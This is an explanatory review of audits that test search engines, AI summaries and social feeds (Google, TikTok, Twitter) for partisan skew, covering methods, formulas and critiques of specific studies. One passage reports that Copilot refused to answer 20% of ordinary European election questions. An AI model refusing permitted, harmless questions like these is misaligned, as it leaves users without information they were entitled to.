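Several of the largest audits have searched for politicians by name, so the search terms come from the ballot and the auditor has little room to choose convenient ones. *Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports the best known of these, a Stanford audit of the 2018 midterms that collected more than 4 million links through daily searches.

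The researchers scored the news sources on a scale built from about 44,000 Twitter users, whom other researchers had classed as liberal or conservative by whether they retweeted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in 2016. Most sources were near the centre, with a slight tilt to the centre-left, according to Stanford News. Highly partisan sites clustered at both ends, especially on the right. The results for Democrats and Republicans were about equally partisan, but the sources for incumbents were far less partisan than those for challengers. This difference may simply reflect incumbents' tendency to hold more moderate positions.

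The finding describes Google in 2018, but a later audit had a similar result. In *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched daily for members of the House of Representatives from September to December 2020. They searched from all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC, and collected 20.1 million pages of results. The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members, and the searcher's location made little difference.

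Wan's group also found that seven websites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of all results, and that Google favoured pages controlled by the politicians over news. This limits what a search for a name can reveal, because the politician's own accounts take up much of the page and Google may have only a handful of articles to choose from for an obscure candidate. It has far more to choose from when someone searches for "immigration".

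Comparing results for the two parties' candidates would reveal a search engine that used partisan sources for one party and neutral ones for the other, but not a skew that affected all candidates equally. If 70% of the news on every candidate's page came from left-leaning outlets, Democrats and Republicans would get identical scores. The Stanford group also examined the overall distribution, but on a scale based on sharing, where zero does not mean neutral.

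Outside the United States, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, searched for all 5,883 candidates in the Swiss federal election of October 2023. They used 240 bots with Zurich addresses and ran the searches twice in the last three weeks of the campaign. Instead of scoring the lean of sources, they measured how prominent news coverage was on each candidate's page:

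prominence = sum of 1/rank for news results / sum of 1/rank for all results

If the top three results are a news article, a government page and another news article, the prominence of news articles is (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 73%.

The largest party, the right-wing Swiss People's Party, had the lowest prominence of any party, although Rohrbach and colleagues had expected candidates from larger parties to score higher. They suggest this is because the party is strong in rural areas, where small newspapers may lack the resources to rank well in search. Men scored higher than women, by 3.9 percentage points in the first round and 2.7 in the second.

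Either gap could come from Google or from the press, because the researchers did not count how many articles existed about each candidate. Candidates with more prominent coverage also won more votes, but a well-known candidate would attract both coverage and votes. The link was also modest. In the first round, a one-unit increase in prominence was associated with 31% more votes, and in the formula above, one unit is the difference between no news results and only news results. A gap of four points would be associated with about 1% more votes.

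### Neutral searches before the 2024 elections

Undecided voters may not search for a candidate at all, so Damião and colleagues used queries that named no party or politician, such as "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for european elections 2024?". Before the European Parliament election ended on June 9, 2024, bots in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal ran six of these queries on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, in English on June 6 and in local languages on June 7. On November 1, four days before the US presidential election, bots in 15 American counties ran a similar set that also included queries about political issues. The two audits collected 4,358 first pages of results.

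The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to find every party, politician or political label in the headlines and web addresses, rather than scoring the outlets. They checked all the European matches by hand and sorted the European parties into five families, from radical left to radical right. The share of results with a political mention ranged from 7% on Bing in Europe to 59% on Google in the United States.

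The radical right was the most frequently mentioned party family on every search engine. The table compares its share of mentions with its shares of press coverage, seats predicted by polls, and seats won in 2019. The table also includes two chatbots, which the researchers asked similar questions.

| | Radical right's share of mentions | Compared with press coverage | Compared with polls | Compared with 2019 seats |
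|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 48% | +17 points | +25 | +32 |
| Bing | 49% | +18 | +26 | +33 |
| DuckDuckGo | 57% | +26 | +33 | +41 |
| Yahoo | 63% | +32 | +39 | +47 |
| ChatGPT | 33% | +2 | +10 | +17 |
| Copilot | 23% | −8 | 0 | +7 |

The figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text lists Google's excess over the polls as 30 points, but the appendix lists it as 24.5, which is consistent with the other figures.

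Press coverage is the most useful comparison. The radical right received 31% of party mentions in popular news outlets, well above its 23% in the polls, so part of the excess over the polls reflects what journalists were writing about. Polls and past seats are also mismatched with the search results because they cover only the five countries where the bots were, while the researchers also counted mentions of foreign parties, including France's National Rally and Brothers of Italy. An Irish page about the National Rally's lead in France would add to the radical right's total, although no Irish voter could choose that party. Such stories can appear in both the press figures and the search results.

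The evidence is also weaker for Google than for DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Because identical bots are not independent, Damião and colleagues ran a second test that counted copies of the same search only once. Google's excess stayed nearly as large, at 15 points over the press, 23 over the polls and 30 over the 2019 seats, but none of these differences was still statistically significant, while all three remained significant on DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Google's results in Germany and Austria also did not follow the general pattern. The tilt towards the radical right is therefore well supported for European search results as a group, but less certain for Google, which most people use.

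### Republican and Democratic issues

In the United States, the two parties got nearly equal attention. When each query counted equally, Republicans received about 55% of Google's party mentions. The difference was larger for issues. Damião and colleagues scored each issue by subtracting the share of Democratic voters who called it important from the share of Republican voters who did, using two surveys from autumn 2024. By this measure, 83% of the issue mentions on Google concerned topics that matter more to Republicans, or 62% when the economy was excluded.

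The appendix shows that both percentages come from topics that were only slightly more important to Republicans. The economy, which voters of both parties care about, accounted for 52% of Google's issue mentions, foreign policy for 16%, taxes and government spending for 13% and violent crime for 1%. Immigration, which the researchers put in a separate category of topics much more important to Republicans, accounted for only 5%, a smaller share than on any of the other search engines.

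Google still gave the slightly Republican topics a larger share of issue mentions than leading newspapers (52%) or the other three search engines (about 28%), and the difference from the newspapers remained significant when each query counted once. But some of the queries asked for the "most important issues" in the election. A headline reporting that voters rank the economy first would answer that question well, yet this method would count it as favoring the Republicans.

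### The chatbots' answers

The chatbots' answers were more balanced than the search results. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right about as often as the press did, and Copilot less often. ChatGPT gave the Greens 10 or 11 points more attention than press coverage or polls would predict, and Copilot gave them 17 or 18 points more. In the US audit, the chatbots rarely named a party, and ChatGPT raised issues roughly in proportion to their importance to voters.

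These results rest on only 205 answers, and the European ones on four questions. ChatGPT's answers did not differ significantly from the press, the polls or the 2019 seats when each question counted once. Copilot refused to answer 20% of the European questions, so its figures cover only the ones it answered. According to the appendix, the ChatGPT answers collected through OpenAI's programming interface date from June 2025, a year after the European election. They made up roughly half of the European chatbot answers, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

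### Why counting mentions gives a different picture

During the same US campaign, Makhortykh's group found mostly left-leaning outlets in Google's results, and Damião's group found mostly Republican topics. Both can be true because the first group recorded who published each article and the second recorded what its headline was about. A German results page, for example, might contain eight articles about the AfD, a radical-right party, all from left-leaning newspapers. An audit of outlets would place that page on the left, while an audit of mentions would assign all of it to the radical right.

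Damião and colleagues did not measure whether mentions of parties were positive or negative, so their counts cannot show whether the attention helped those parties. Many of the European headlines may have been warnings about the far right. The researchers cite earlier election studies to argue that visibility influences votes whatever the tone, but they did not test this on their own search results.

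They also wrote the queries themselves. "European elections choose party" is neutral, but it reads more like a researcher's phrase than something a voter would type. Their second test gives every query the same weight, although voters may have used one a thousand times as often as another. Many of the results were official voting information. If the popular queries returned mostly results of that kind, the typical voter saw much less of the skew than these averages suggest.

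## Recording the results that real people see

In all of these audits, researchers chose the queries, and bots with no history ran them. Researchers also record results pages on volunteers' computers to learn what people really type and what a search engine returns when it has years of data on the user.

### How the recording works

Researchers usually record these results with a browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes one that GESIS, a German social science institute, has used with more than 1,000 people who also answer its surveys. When a participant opens a page, the extension saves the page's code as the browser displayed it, along with clicks and scrolling, and sends the data to the institute. Saving the page is useful because a researcher who repeated a participant's search later might get a different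 one.

Such a program could also copy someone's emails or bank statements. GESIS Surf therefore checks each address against a list of rules before anything leaves the computer. On an email site it records the site's name but not the page, and on a pornographic site it withholds the name too. Participants can also pause recording for 15 minutes. But the extension copies in full any site that isn't on the list, even if the site is sensitive.

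*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) reprints a 2020 consent form that shows how much researchers may ask of participants. The study's browser extension copied pages from Google Search, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and ran its own searches in the background once a week. The researchers removed identifying information before the pages left the browser, and participants could ask them to delete everything. Even so, a list of someone's searches can identify them, because people look up their own names and illnesses.

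In a data donation, participants give researchers their own records, for instance by copying links from a results page or downloading their search history from Google. A search history lists queries and clicks but not the results a person ignored, so researchers can't tell from it everything Google showed. Researchers have also collected X feeds from volunteers.

Both methods produce small, self-selected samples. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) accepted only people who used Chrome as their sole browser and Google as their main search engine, and who had visited at least 25 sites over at least 10 of the previous 20 days. Participants also had to let researchers monitor their browsing for two weeks. Most research extensions run only on desktop computers, so they miss searches on phones.

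### Set searches in real browsers

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, explain how the 2018 audit of 187 people worked. They recruited participants online in the weeks after Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The extension ran 105 queries instead of using the participants' own searches. These were 21 terms, such as "Donald Trump", "liberal" and "Russia", and the four queries that Google suggested for each. It ran every query in two windows at once, a normal one with the participant's cookies and login, and an incognito one without them.

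The researchers compared each pair of pages with a measure called rank-biased overlap, which penalises differences near the top more heavily:

personalisation = 1 − (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is 1 if both pages have the same first result and 0 if not, A₂ is the share of the top two results that the pages have in common, and so on. Identical lists score 0 and lists with nothing in common score 1. The researchers set p at 0.938 so that the first 13 positions, which get about 80% of clicks, would also get about 80% of the weight.

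They collected pairs of pages for 15,337 queries and found relatively little personalisation. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to a Google account and did not differ significantly by political party. Participants with only a weak opinion of Trump, for or against, had the most personalised results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a filter bubble, under which committed partisans should have the most personalised results.

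This measure records how much a page changed, but not whether it moved left or right. It also misses personalisation by location, since both windows were on the same computer. Hannák's group used a second new account to measure noise, but this audit had no second incognito window to do the same, so some of the small difference it found may be random.

Robertson and colleagues used their Twitter-sharing scores to find which way the ranking moved the page. Results near the bottom leaned further left than those near the top, so giving the top results more weight moved the average page to the right. Suppose a page has four results with scores of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, from top to bottom, where negative scores lean left. The plain average is −0.15, and the output bias, which gives the top results more weight, is −0.075, so the ranking has moved the page to the right even though none of the results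 leans right.

The layout of the page may explain part of this. Google's boxes of news articles usually appeared near the top, and Fox News was the third most common source in them, after The New York Times and CNN. It was not among the ten most common sites in the ordinary results, which filled most of the lower positions. An auditor who saved only the ordinary links would have missed how often Fox News appeared near the top. Google's fact boxes took the first position on 35% of pages, but 65.5% of them had no link that the researchers could extract, so there was no site to score.

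The weakest part of the audit is its sample. Of the 187 participants, 47% were Democrats and only 22% (about 41 people) had a positive opinion of Trump, when his approval in polls was about 42%.

### What Google showed and what people clicked

A later study by an overlapping team, published in *Nature* in 2023, used a browser extension to record people's own searches. It collected 102,114 search results from 275 participants during the 2018 election season and 226,035 from 418 participants in 2020 (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge*). The study separately recorded the links Google showed (exposure) and two forms of engagement: the links people followed from the results page and the sites they visited in their wider browsing.

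According to Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*, participants' politics had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but was more consistently related to which results they followed. Participants also engaged with more partisan content overall than they had seen in their search results.

*'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* (Hendrix, 2022) reported figures for unreliable news that came from an early draft of the study.

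| Share that was unreliable news (draft figures) | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in Google results | 2.1% | 0.77% |
| Engagement | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Engagement was 1.7 times exposure in 2018 and 2.7 times in 2020. Strong Republicans engaged with significantly more unreliable news than strong Democrats in both years. Fewer than a quarter of the participants accounted for most of the exposure, so the averages don't describe a typical participant. The draft also described a "weak filter bubble effect" in the search results, rather than no effect.

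The gap between exposure and engagement matters to anyone who blames an algorithm for what people read. In a made-up example, Google shows Democrats and Republicans the same pages, and 60% of the links on them lean left.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning share of links shown | 60% | 60% |
| Left-leaning links followed | 30% | 10% |
| Right-leaning links followed | 10% | 30% |
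| Left-leaning share of pages read | 82% | 33% |

Google treated both groups identically, but their browsing histories were so different that someone who had only those histories might conclude that Google had caused the difference. To blame the algorithm, a critic needs to know what it displayed, and browsing histories don't contain that.

The same table shows that both parties see the same pages, but that those pages lean left. The *Nature* study doesn't clear Google of Trump's charge, because it tested for a filter bubble and not for political bias.

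Exposure and engagement both depend on the algorithm and the user. People choose their queries, so two partisans may see different results because they typed different words. That makes the small differences in exposure more impressive, since participants could have searched their way into a bubble. Clicks also depend on the ranking. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson cite industry data in which the top three results get more than half of all clicks. An observational study therefore cannot establish the claim in Scientific American's headline, *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online*.

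Other tracking data show a similar pattern. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how politically mixed each news site's visitors were, using the variance of their positions on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance averaged 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through it, so search gave sites a somewhat more mixed audience. A 2015 study also found that users' choices mattered more than the algorithm on Facebook, though Quartz pointed out that the researchers worked for Facebook.

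In *Searching for Affirmation*, however, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues recruited undergraduates and reported a filter bubble effect in Google searches about abortion, which they attributed to the partisan audiences themselves. This could be compatible with the *Nature* study, because people with opposite views have more reason to word their queries differently on a single divisive topic than in ordinary searching.

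### Copying links by hand from five platforms

In *More of the Same?*, Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023) collected results without an extension. In May 2019 they paid 1,598 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to search Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter while logged in to their own accounts. Each person searched for one of four terms ("immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime") and pasted the top three links from each platform into a form. The researchers collected 28,475 valid links.

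The researchers called a platform's results highly homogeneous if liberals, moderates and conservatives shared at least three of their four most common sources. All five platforms met this standard for all four terms. Location made slightly more difference than politics, mainly because Google sent people who searched for "state Republicans" to their own state's party.

The researchers set this standard themselves, and it is fairly loose. On Google News, 93.8% of liberals who searched for "immigration" saw a link to The New York Times, compared with 85.2% of conservatives, and the study counted these as the same. Only 14.5% of the participants were conservative, or about 60 for each search term. With so few conservatives, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real difference. The study also compared sources, not articles, so two groups that got different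 articles from the same newspaper would look identical.

The platforms differed from one another much more than the users did:

- Google News and the Top Stories box mostly led to large national news organisations, many of them newspapers.
- YouTube favoured television networks.
- Google's ordinary results favoured reference sites such as Wikipedia and official websites.
- Twitter often showed individual journalists.
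- Facebook mixed groups, news, entertainment and government pages, and gave more prominence than the others to two conservative sites, the Washington Examiner and the Daily Caller.

Across all five platforms, Fox News appeared nearly as often as The New York Times and The Washington Post. In a similar study in 2016, Nechushtai and Lewis had hardly seen it on Google News. They and Zamith take the new result as evidence against the Republican complaint that technology companies deliberately stifle conservative voices. It is good evidence that these companies weren't hiding Fox News, but weaker evidence about smaller conservative sites, because the searches rarely turned up small outlets of any kind and the researchers did not count what each side had published. They also tested only the search boxes, so the study can't settle complaints about the feeds on Facebook and Twitter.

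### Searches since the arrival of AI summaries

All these recordings predate 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries it puts above or among the links. Two newer panel studies recorded how people use pages with these summaries.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults belonged to an online panel recruited by sampling postal addresses, which makes them more representative than volunteers from a jobs website. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

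The tracking software recorded only the addresses people visited, so the researchers ran the searches again in April to see the results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) acknowledges that the summaries may have changed in between. The links may have changed too, and a click on a link that had disappeared by April would not have counted as a click on a result, which could partly explain the low click rates. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded pages as they appeared, and half of the searches without a summary led to a click on an outside site. However, they also used a different sample and counted searches instead of visits.

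Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment in January and February 2026. Their browser extension hid Google's AI summaries from 374 randomly chosen users and moved the other results up to fill the space, while 396 others saw Google as usual. About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside sites when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a drop of 38%. Agarwal and Sen later put the drop at 39.8%. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Over 95% of users in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

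This is the strongest evidence here that engagement is not purely the user's choice, because users were randomly assigned to see the summaries or not. An extension could use the same technique to test political claims directly, by swapping the order of left-leaning and right-leaning results for randomly chosen users and measuring how much of their partisan clicking depends on the ranking.

Both of these studies were about traffic to websites, not politics. Pew found that 5% of AI summaries and 5% of standard results linked to news sites, but it did not score those sites for political lean. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2018 or 2023 comparisons between partisans on pages with AI summaries, so the finding that Google shows both parties much the same news applies to an older results page. A repeat would now need to score more than links. In Agarwal and Sen's control group,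 72% of searches that produced a summary ended without a click to any outside site, and on a phone the summary may display no sources until the user asks for them. For many of those searches, the summary's wording may be the only political content the person reads.

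## Testing feeds with simulated user accounts

A social feed responds to what a user has watched, liked or followed rather than to a query, so an auditor who wants to control the input has to simulate users.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), from New York University Abu Dhabi, is the most detailed audit of this kind. It covers the last six months of the presidential campaign. The team chose TikTok because its "For You" feed picks nearly everything a user sees, while people on YouTube or Facebook choose more for themselves.

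### How the TikTok audit worked

Each week from April 30 to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on 21 Android phones. They assigned nine accounts to each party, three each in New York, Texas and Georgia, and kept three more in Georgia neutral. They used software to fake each phone's GPS position and routed its traffic through their own servers rather than a commercial service, which TikTok might have recognised. Every account had a stated age between 22 and 24.

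A run lasted a week, with one day for training and six for watching the feed:

1. A partisan account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels that supported its party, for one minute each. This made up to 400 videos. Neutral accounts skipped this step.
2. The account then paused for 24 hours, since nonstop viewing could have exposed it as a bot.
3. It opened the For You feed about once an hour, watched the first ten videos for up to ten seconds each and saved their addresses.
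4. At the end of the week the researchers wiped the phone and started again with a new account.

To find the training channels, the team searched TikTok for words such as "Trump" and "Biden" and listed 54 channels that consistently supported one party. It paired Democratic channels with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes, and used the ten closest pairs. Two Republican channels later disappeared, so the team added two more pairs.

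Many runs failed because TikTok suspended the account or the phone lost its connection. Texas produced no usable runs from late July to mid-September. Uneven losses between Democratic and Republican accounts could have created a skew, so the researchers matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter. They kept only pairs in which both accounts had watched at least 150 videos, which left 323 of 567 runs, with 284,093 recommended videos. Their registered plan had set the minimum at 500, but the accounts watched fewer videos than expected.

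Three language models then used the transcripts to classify whether each video was political and, if so, whether it supported or attacked a party. Each video received the majority label. When three politics students labelled 500 transcripts, the models' majority matched the students' on 95.7% of the stance labels.

An auditor should also check that the training worked. Political videos made up between 22% and 32% of the transcribed videos that partisan accounts saw, compared with 3.8% for neutral accounts, so TikTok had clearly detected the partisan accounts' interest in politics. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) used only the 17 trained accounts whose feeds showed the intended lean, then compared the comments that TikTok showed them under 65 neutral election videos. The top comments were mostly the same, but under some videos their order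 differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than between accounts on the same side.

### What the accounts saw

Ibrahim and colleagues counted a video as Republican-aligned if it supported Republicans or attacked Democrats, and as Democratic-aligned in the reverse case. An account's score is

score = Republican-aligned share − Democratic-aligned share

where both are shares of the political videos it saw. In Georgia, Republican accounts averaged +0.37 and Democratic accounts −0.13. Each side mostly saw its own party's content, which is ordinary personalisation. The skew lies in the unequal distances from zero, and adding the two scores measures it:

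skew = 0.37 + (−0.13) = +0.24

The skew is the sum of the two groups' scores, so a feed that treated the sides alike would score zero. The *Nature* paper describes the skew as one score minus the other, but that would give 0.50 here and make even a perfectly symmetrical feed appear skewed. The paper also notes that the skew stayed fairly stable while the two groups moved apart, which makes sense only for the sum.

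The main finding is that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more same-party content than Democratic accounts did (11.8% elsewhere in the paper), and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more opposing content than Republican accounts did. These figures must be percentage points, based on the stance shares in an earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025). The table adds up those shares for each kind of account.

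| Share of political videos | Georgia | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-party, Republican accounts | 58.7% | 51.6% | 57.4% |
| Same-party, Democratic accounts | 39.7% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Opposing, Republican accounts | 7.7% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Opposing, Democratic accounts | 17.3% | 16.4% | 18.4% |

Opposing videos took up about twice as large a share for Democratic accounts as for Republican ones, a much larger relative difference than 7.5%. The gaps in the table are 15 to 23 percentage points for same-party videos and 7 to 11 for opposing ones, and most of them are bigger than the headline figures. The headline figures are probably averages over accounts or weeks, while the table pools all the videos.

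Both sets of figures cover only political videos. Out of 100 transcribed videos of all kinds in Georgia, a Democratic account saw about 13 that favoured its own party and between five and six that favoured the other. A Republican account saw about 17 that favoured its own party and about two that favoured the other.

Nearly all of the difference in how much opposing content the two sides saw came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the political videos that Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were similarly rare for both sides, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones. Opposing videos were most common on immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts, and on abortion for Republican ones.

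The neutral accounts never watched the training channels, yet about 24% of the political videos they saw were Republican-aligned and 7% were Democratic-aligned. This suggests that the training channels do not explain the whole skew, but the neutral accounts saw few political videos.

### Whether popularity explains the gap

TikTok could have produced this skew simply by promoting popular videos, if Republican ones were more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues modelled a feed driven only by public engagement figures. For each week, a model drew a random sample from the videos the accounts had seen so far, giving videos with more likes, for example, a better chance of selection. The researchers repeated the draw 100 times and calculated the average skew. Other models used plays, shares, comments, followers or combinations of these, and some favoured recent videos.

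None of the models came close to the observed skew of 0.204. Their results, as listed in the 2025 version, run from −0.08 to +0.036, and most lean Democratic. The *Nature* paper gives the number of models as 48 in one place and 39 in another, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The observed skew was small, and within the models' range, among videos that supported a party. For videos that attacked a party, it was 0.19, and no model exceeded 0.022.

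These models rule out a feed that shows everyone the most popular videos, but TikTok personalises its feed, and the public totals don't show who watched a video or for how long. If Democrats tended to watch attacks on Democrats to the end, out of anger or agreement, TikTok would have a reason to show Democrats more of those videos, and the models would not account for that.

If Democrats were drawn to Republican-aligned videos, they should have left many comments there, so the team examined a sample of 500 comments. It found that 8.5% of those on Republican-aligned videos favoured Democrats, while 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned videos favoured Republicans. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the explanation predicts. This is some evidence against the explanation, but people can watch a video without commenting.

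Ibrahim and colleagues also estimated that a hidden measure such as viewing time could explain the gap only if it favoured Republican videos at least 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, shares and plays did in combination. The combined measure favoured them by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the hidden measure would have to favour them by about 0.2, which would be large but not implausible. The researchers accept that they cannot identify the cause.

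### Weak points in the design

Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the creators they watch, it may have placed the Republican accounts with a more partisan audience. The Republican accounts also watched fewer training videos, an average of 312 to 317 depending on the state, compared with 341 to 377 for Democratic accounts. Having less training probably reduced the same-party content they received, yet they still got more of it than the Democratic accounts did. A repeat of the audit could largely settle whether the type of channel mattered by training some accounts only on office holders and others only on independent creators.

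The labels may be a bigger problem. The researchers treated every attack on Democrats as Republican-aligned, but the left attacks Democrats too. During the campaign, many young left-wing Americans condemned President Biden's support for Israel in the Gaza war. The 2025 version lists 239 anti-Democratic videos about Israel and Gaza and only 17 pro-Republican ones. Another 288 anti-Democratic videos concerned Biden's withdrawal from the race, which many Democrats had demanded. If left-wing critics made many of these videos, TikTok may have been showing Democratic accounts criticism from their own side. This would also help explain why the skew was much larger for attacks than for praise. Labelling each attack by its creator's politics would test this idea.

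Only 22.8% of the distinct videos had an English transcript. Students watched samples of the rest and found fewer political videos, with no significant difference in how those split between the parties. This is reassuring, but the samples included so few political videos that the check could have missed a moderate difference. The results don't cover videos in Spanish or messages conveyed only by images.

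The accounts also behaved unlike real users, who skip some videos and finish others. They watched every recommended video for up to ten seconds, whether it praised or attacked their party. Each account lasted a week, so the findings describe what TikTok recommends to new users in their early twenties. Gender may also affect recommendations. According to NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?*, a Washington Post analysis of real viewing histories found that women saw more content about Kamala Harris and men more about Trump. Ibrahim's team gave its accounts random common names and did not compare men with women.

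The team surveyed 1,008 real TikTok users in the US to see whether they had noticed the skew. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report a shift towards their own side. But the questions covered March 2024 to early 2025, which included Trump's victory and inauguration. Those events would have filled many feeds with pro-Trump videos even if TikTok's ranking had no partisan bias.

Some press coverage claimed much more than the evidence supported. IBTimes UK said in the headline of *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026) that the study confirmed algorithms had "Pushed Trump to Victory". In *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said they had measured exposure and "can't say this changed anyone's vote". His colleague Yasir Zaki added that they had documented outcomes, not intent.

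The results also predate the January 2026 takeover of TikTok's US business, under which the recommendation software was to be retrained on American users' data. Before the November 2026 midterms, TikTok stressed its security and reliability, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok outlines US election preparations*. Those assurances don't cover partisan skew, and measuring it would take a new audit. That may be harder now, because TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11, 2024, and ended the team's data collection.

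### Why videos from one account are not independent

The audit recorded 284,093 videos, but they carry less information than the same number of independent observations would, because TikTok picks videos for an account partly based on what that account has already watched. If an account happens to get several anti-Biden videos on its first day, it may get more all week, and hundreds of its videos would then result from that first day's chance selection.

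Statisticians call such data clustered. When every account watches the same number of videos, the size of an equally informative independent sample is

effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where N is the total number of videos, m is the number per account and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two videos from the same account. If ρ is 0, videos from one account are no more alike than videos from different accounts with the same training. If ρ is 1, each account's videos all have the same lean, and the effective sample is just the number of accounts.

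Suppose 323 accounts watch 880 videos each, about the average in the TikTok audit, and ρ is only 0.01:

effective sample = 284,240 / (1 + 879 × 0.01) = 284,240 / 9.79 ≈ 29,000

A correlation too small to notice in any single feed has cut the effective sample size to about a tenth and made the margin of error roughly three times as wide. An auditor can also use the formula to decide how to spend a budget.

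| Design, with ρ = 0.01 | Videos | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 323 accounts, 880 videos each | 284,240 | 29,000 |
| 323 accounts, 1,760 videos each | 568,480 | 30,600 |
| 646 accounts, 880 videos each | 568,480 | 58,100 |

Doubling the number of accounts doubles the effective sample, while doubling the viewing time adds about 5%. The effective sample from 323 accounts could never exceed 32,300 (323 divided by 0.01), however long they watched.

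The correction for the TikTok findings depends on how many videos from each account entered the analysis. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that only about 60 per partisan account were both transcribed and political. With ρ still at 0.01, the effective sample would shrink by a factor of 1.6 instead of ten. But the correlation in political lean could easily be higher, since each account's feed develops its own mix of political videos.

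Some of the paper's simpler tests treat every video as independent. A reader can roughly correct them by dividing the test statistic by the same factor. A result is significant at the usual level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. For attacks on an account's own party, the statistic was 234, which would still be 23 after a tenfold correction. For praise of the other party, it was 4.94, and even the factor of 1.6 reduces it to 3.1. The finding about attacks therefore remains significant after the correction, but the small difference in praise could be due to chance.

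Accounts running in the same week are not fully independent either. When Biden withdrew in July, all of them were likely to see videos about it. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for clustering by both account and week in their main regressions. An auditor without the statistical software for this can calculate one score per account and compare those scores, which handles clustering by account but not by week.

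### Audits of YouTube and Twitter

The same team had audited YouTube before TikTok. Its TikTok paper, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that the YouTube study, published in 2023, found that the platform's political recommendations in the United States leaned left. The opposite results make it harder to argue that the team or its method always finds a skew towards Republicans. They don't show that one company is more biased than the other, because the audits covered different years and YouTube's users have more control over what they watch next than TikTok's.

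Simulated accounts on Twitter need a different kind of training because users build much of their feed by following others. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, studied the 2022 midterm elections with accounts that followed people but never liked or posted anything. In September 2022 they created 20 accounts and had each follow one Senate candidate in a close race, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Twice a day, each account followed six more users. Half of the accounts chose from people retweeted by those they already followed, and the other half chose from Twitter's suggestions.

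By November, five of the 18 accounts with complete data had left-leaning networks, five had right-leaning ones and eight had mixed ones. From November 2 to 25, the accounts logged in twice a day and saved the first 50 tweets from each of two feeds, one ranked and one chronological, for a total of 90,544 tweets. The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on which accounts that author retweeted.

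The average author in the ranked feed was 0.12 further right than in the chronological feed, and the ranking shifted all three groups in the same direction. The people an account followed mattered far more than the ranking, with the average differing by 1.54 between right-leaning and left-leaning networks, about 13 times as much. Elon Musk had bought Twitter only days before the recording began, so changes he made to the feed in later years cannot explain the shift caused by the ranking.

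Duskin and colleagues handled clustering by comparing the two feeds within each account and using a statistical model that allows for differences between accounts. That makes the figure of 0.12 fairly precise. They used only ten accounts to compare left-leaning and right-leaning networks, but the difference is so large that the small sample hardly matters.

The ranking had effects that an average lean score would not show. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw at least one tweet about a false or unsupported election rumour in 14% of sessions on the chronological feed and 28% on the ranked one. Left-leaning accounts saw 89 links to unreliable sites on the chronological feed and 14 on the ranked feed, but the ranked feed contained far fewer links of any kind, and the unreliable share rose from 3.8% to 9.0%. An audit could therefore make the ranking look protective by reporting only the number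 of unreliable links, or harmful by reporting only their share.

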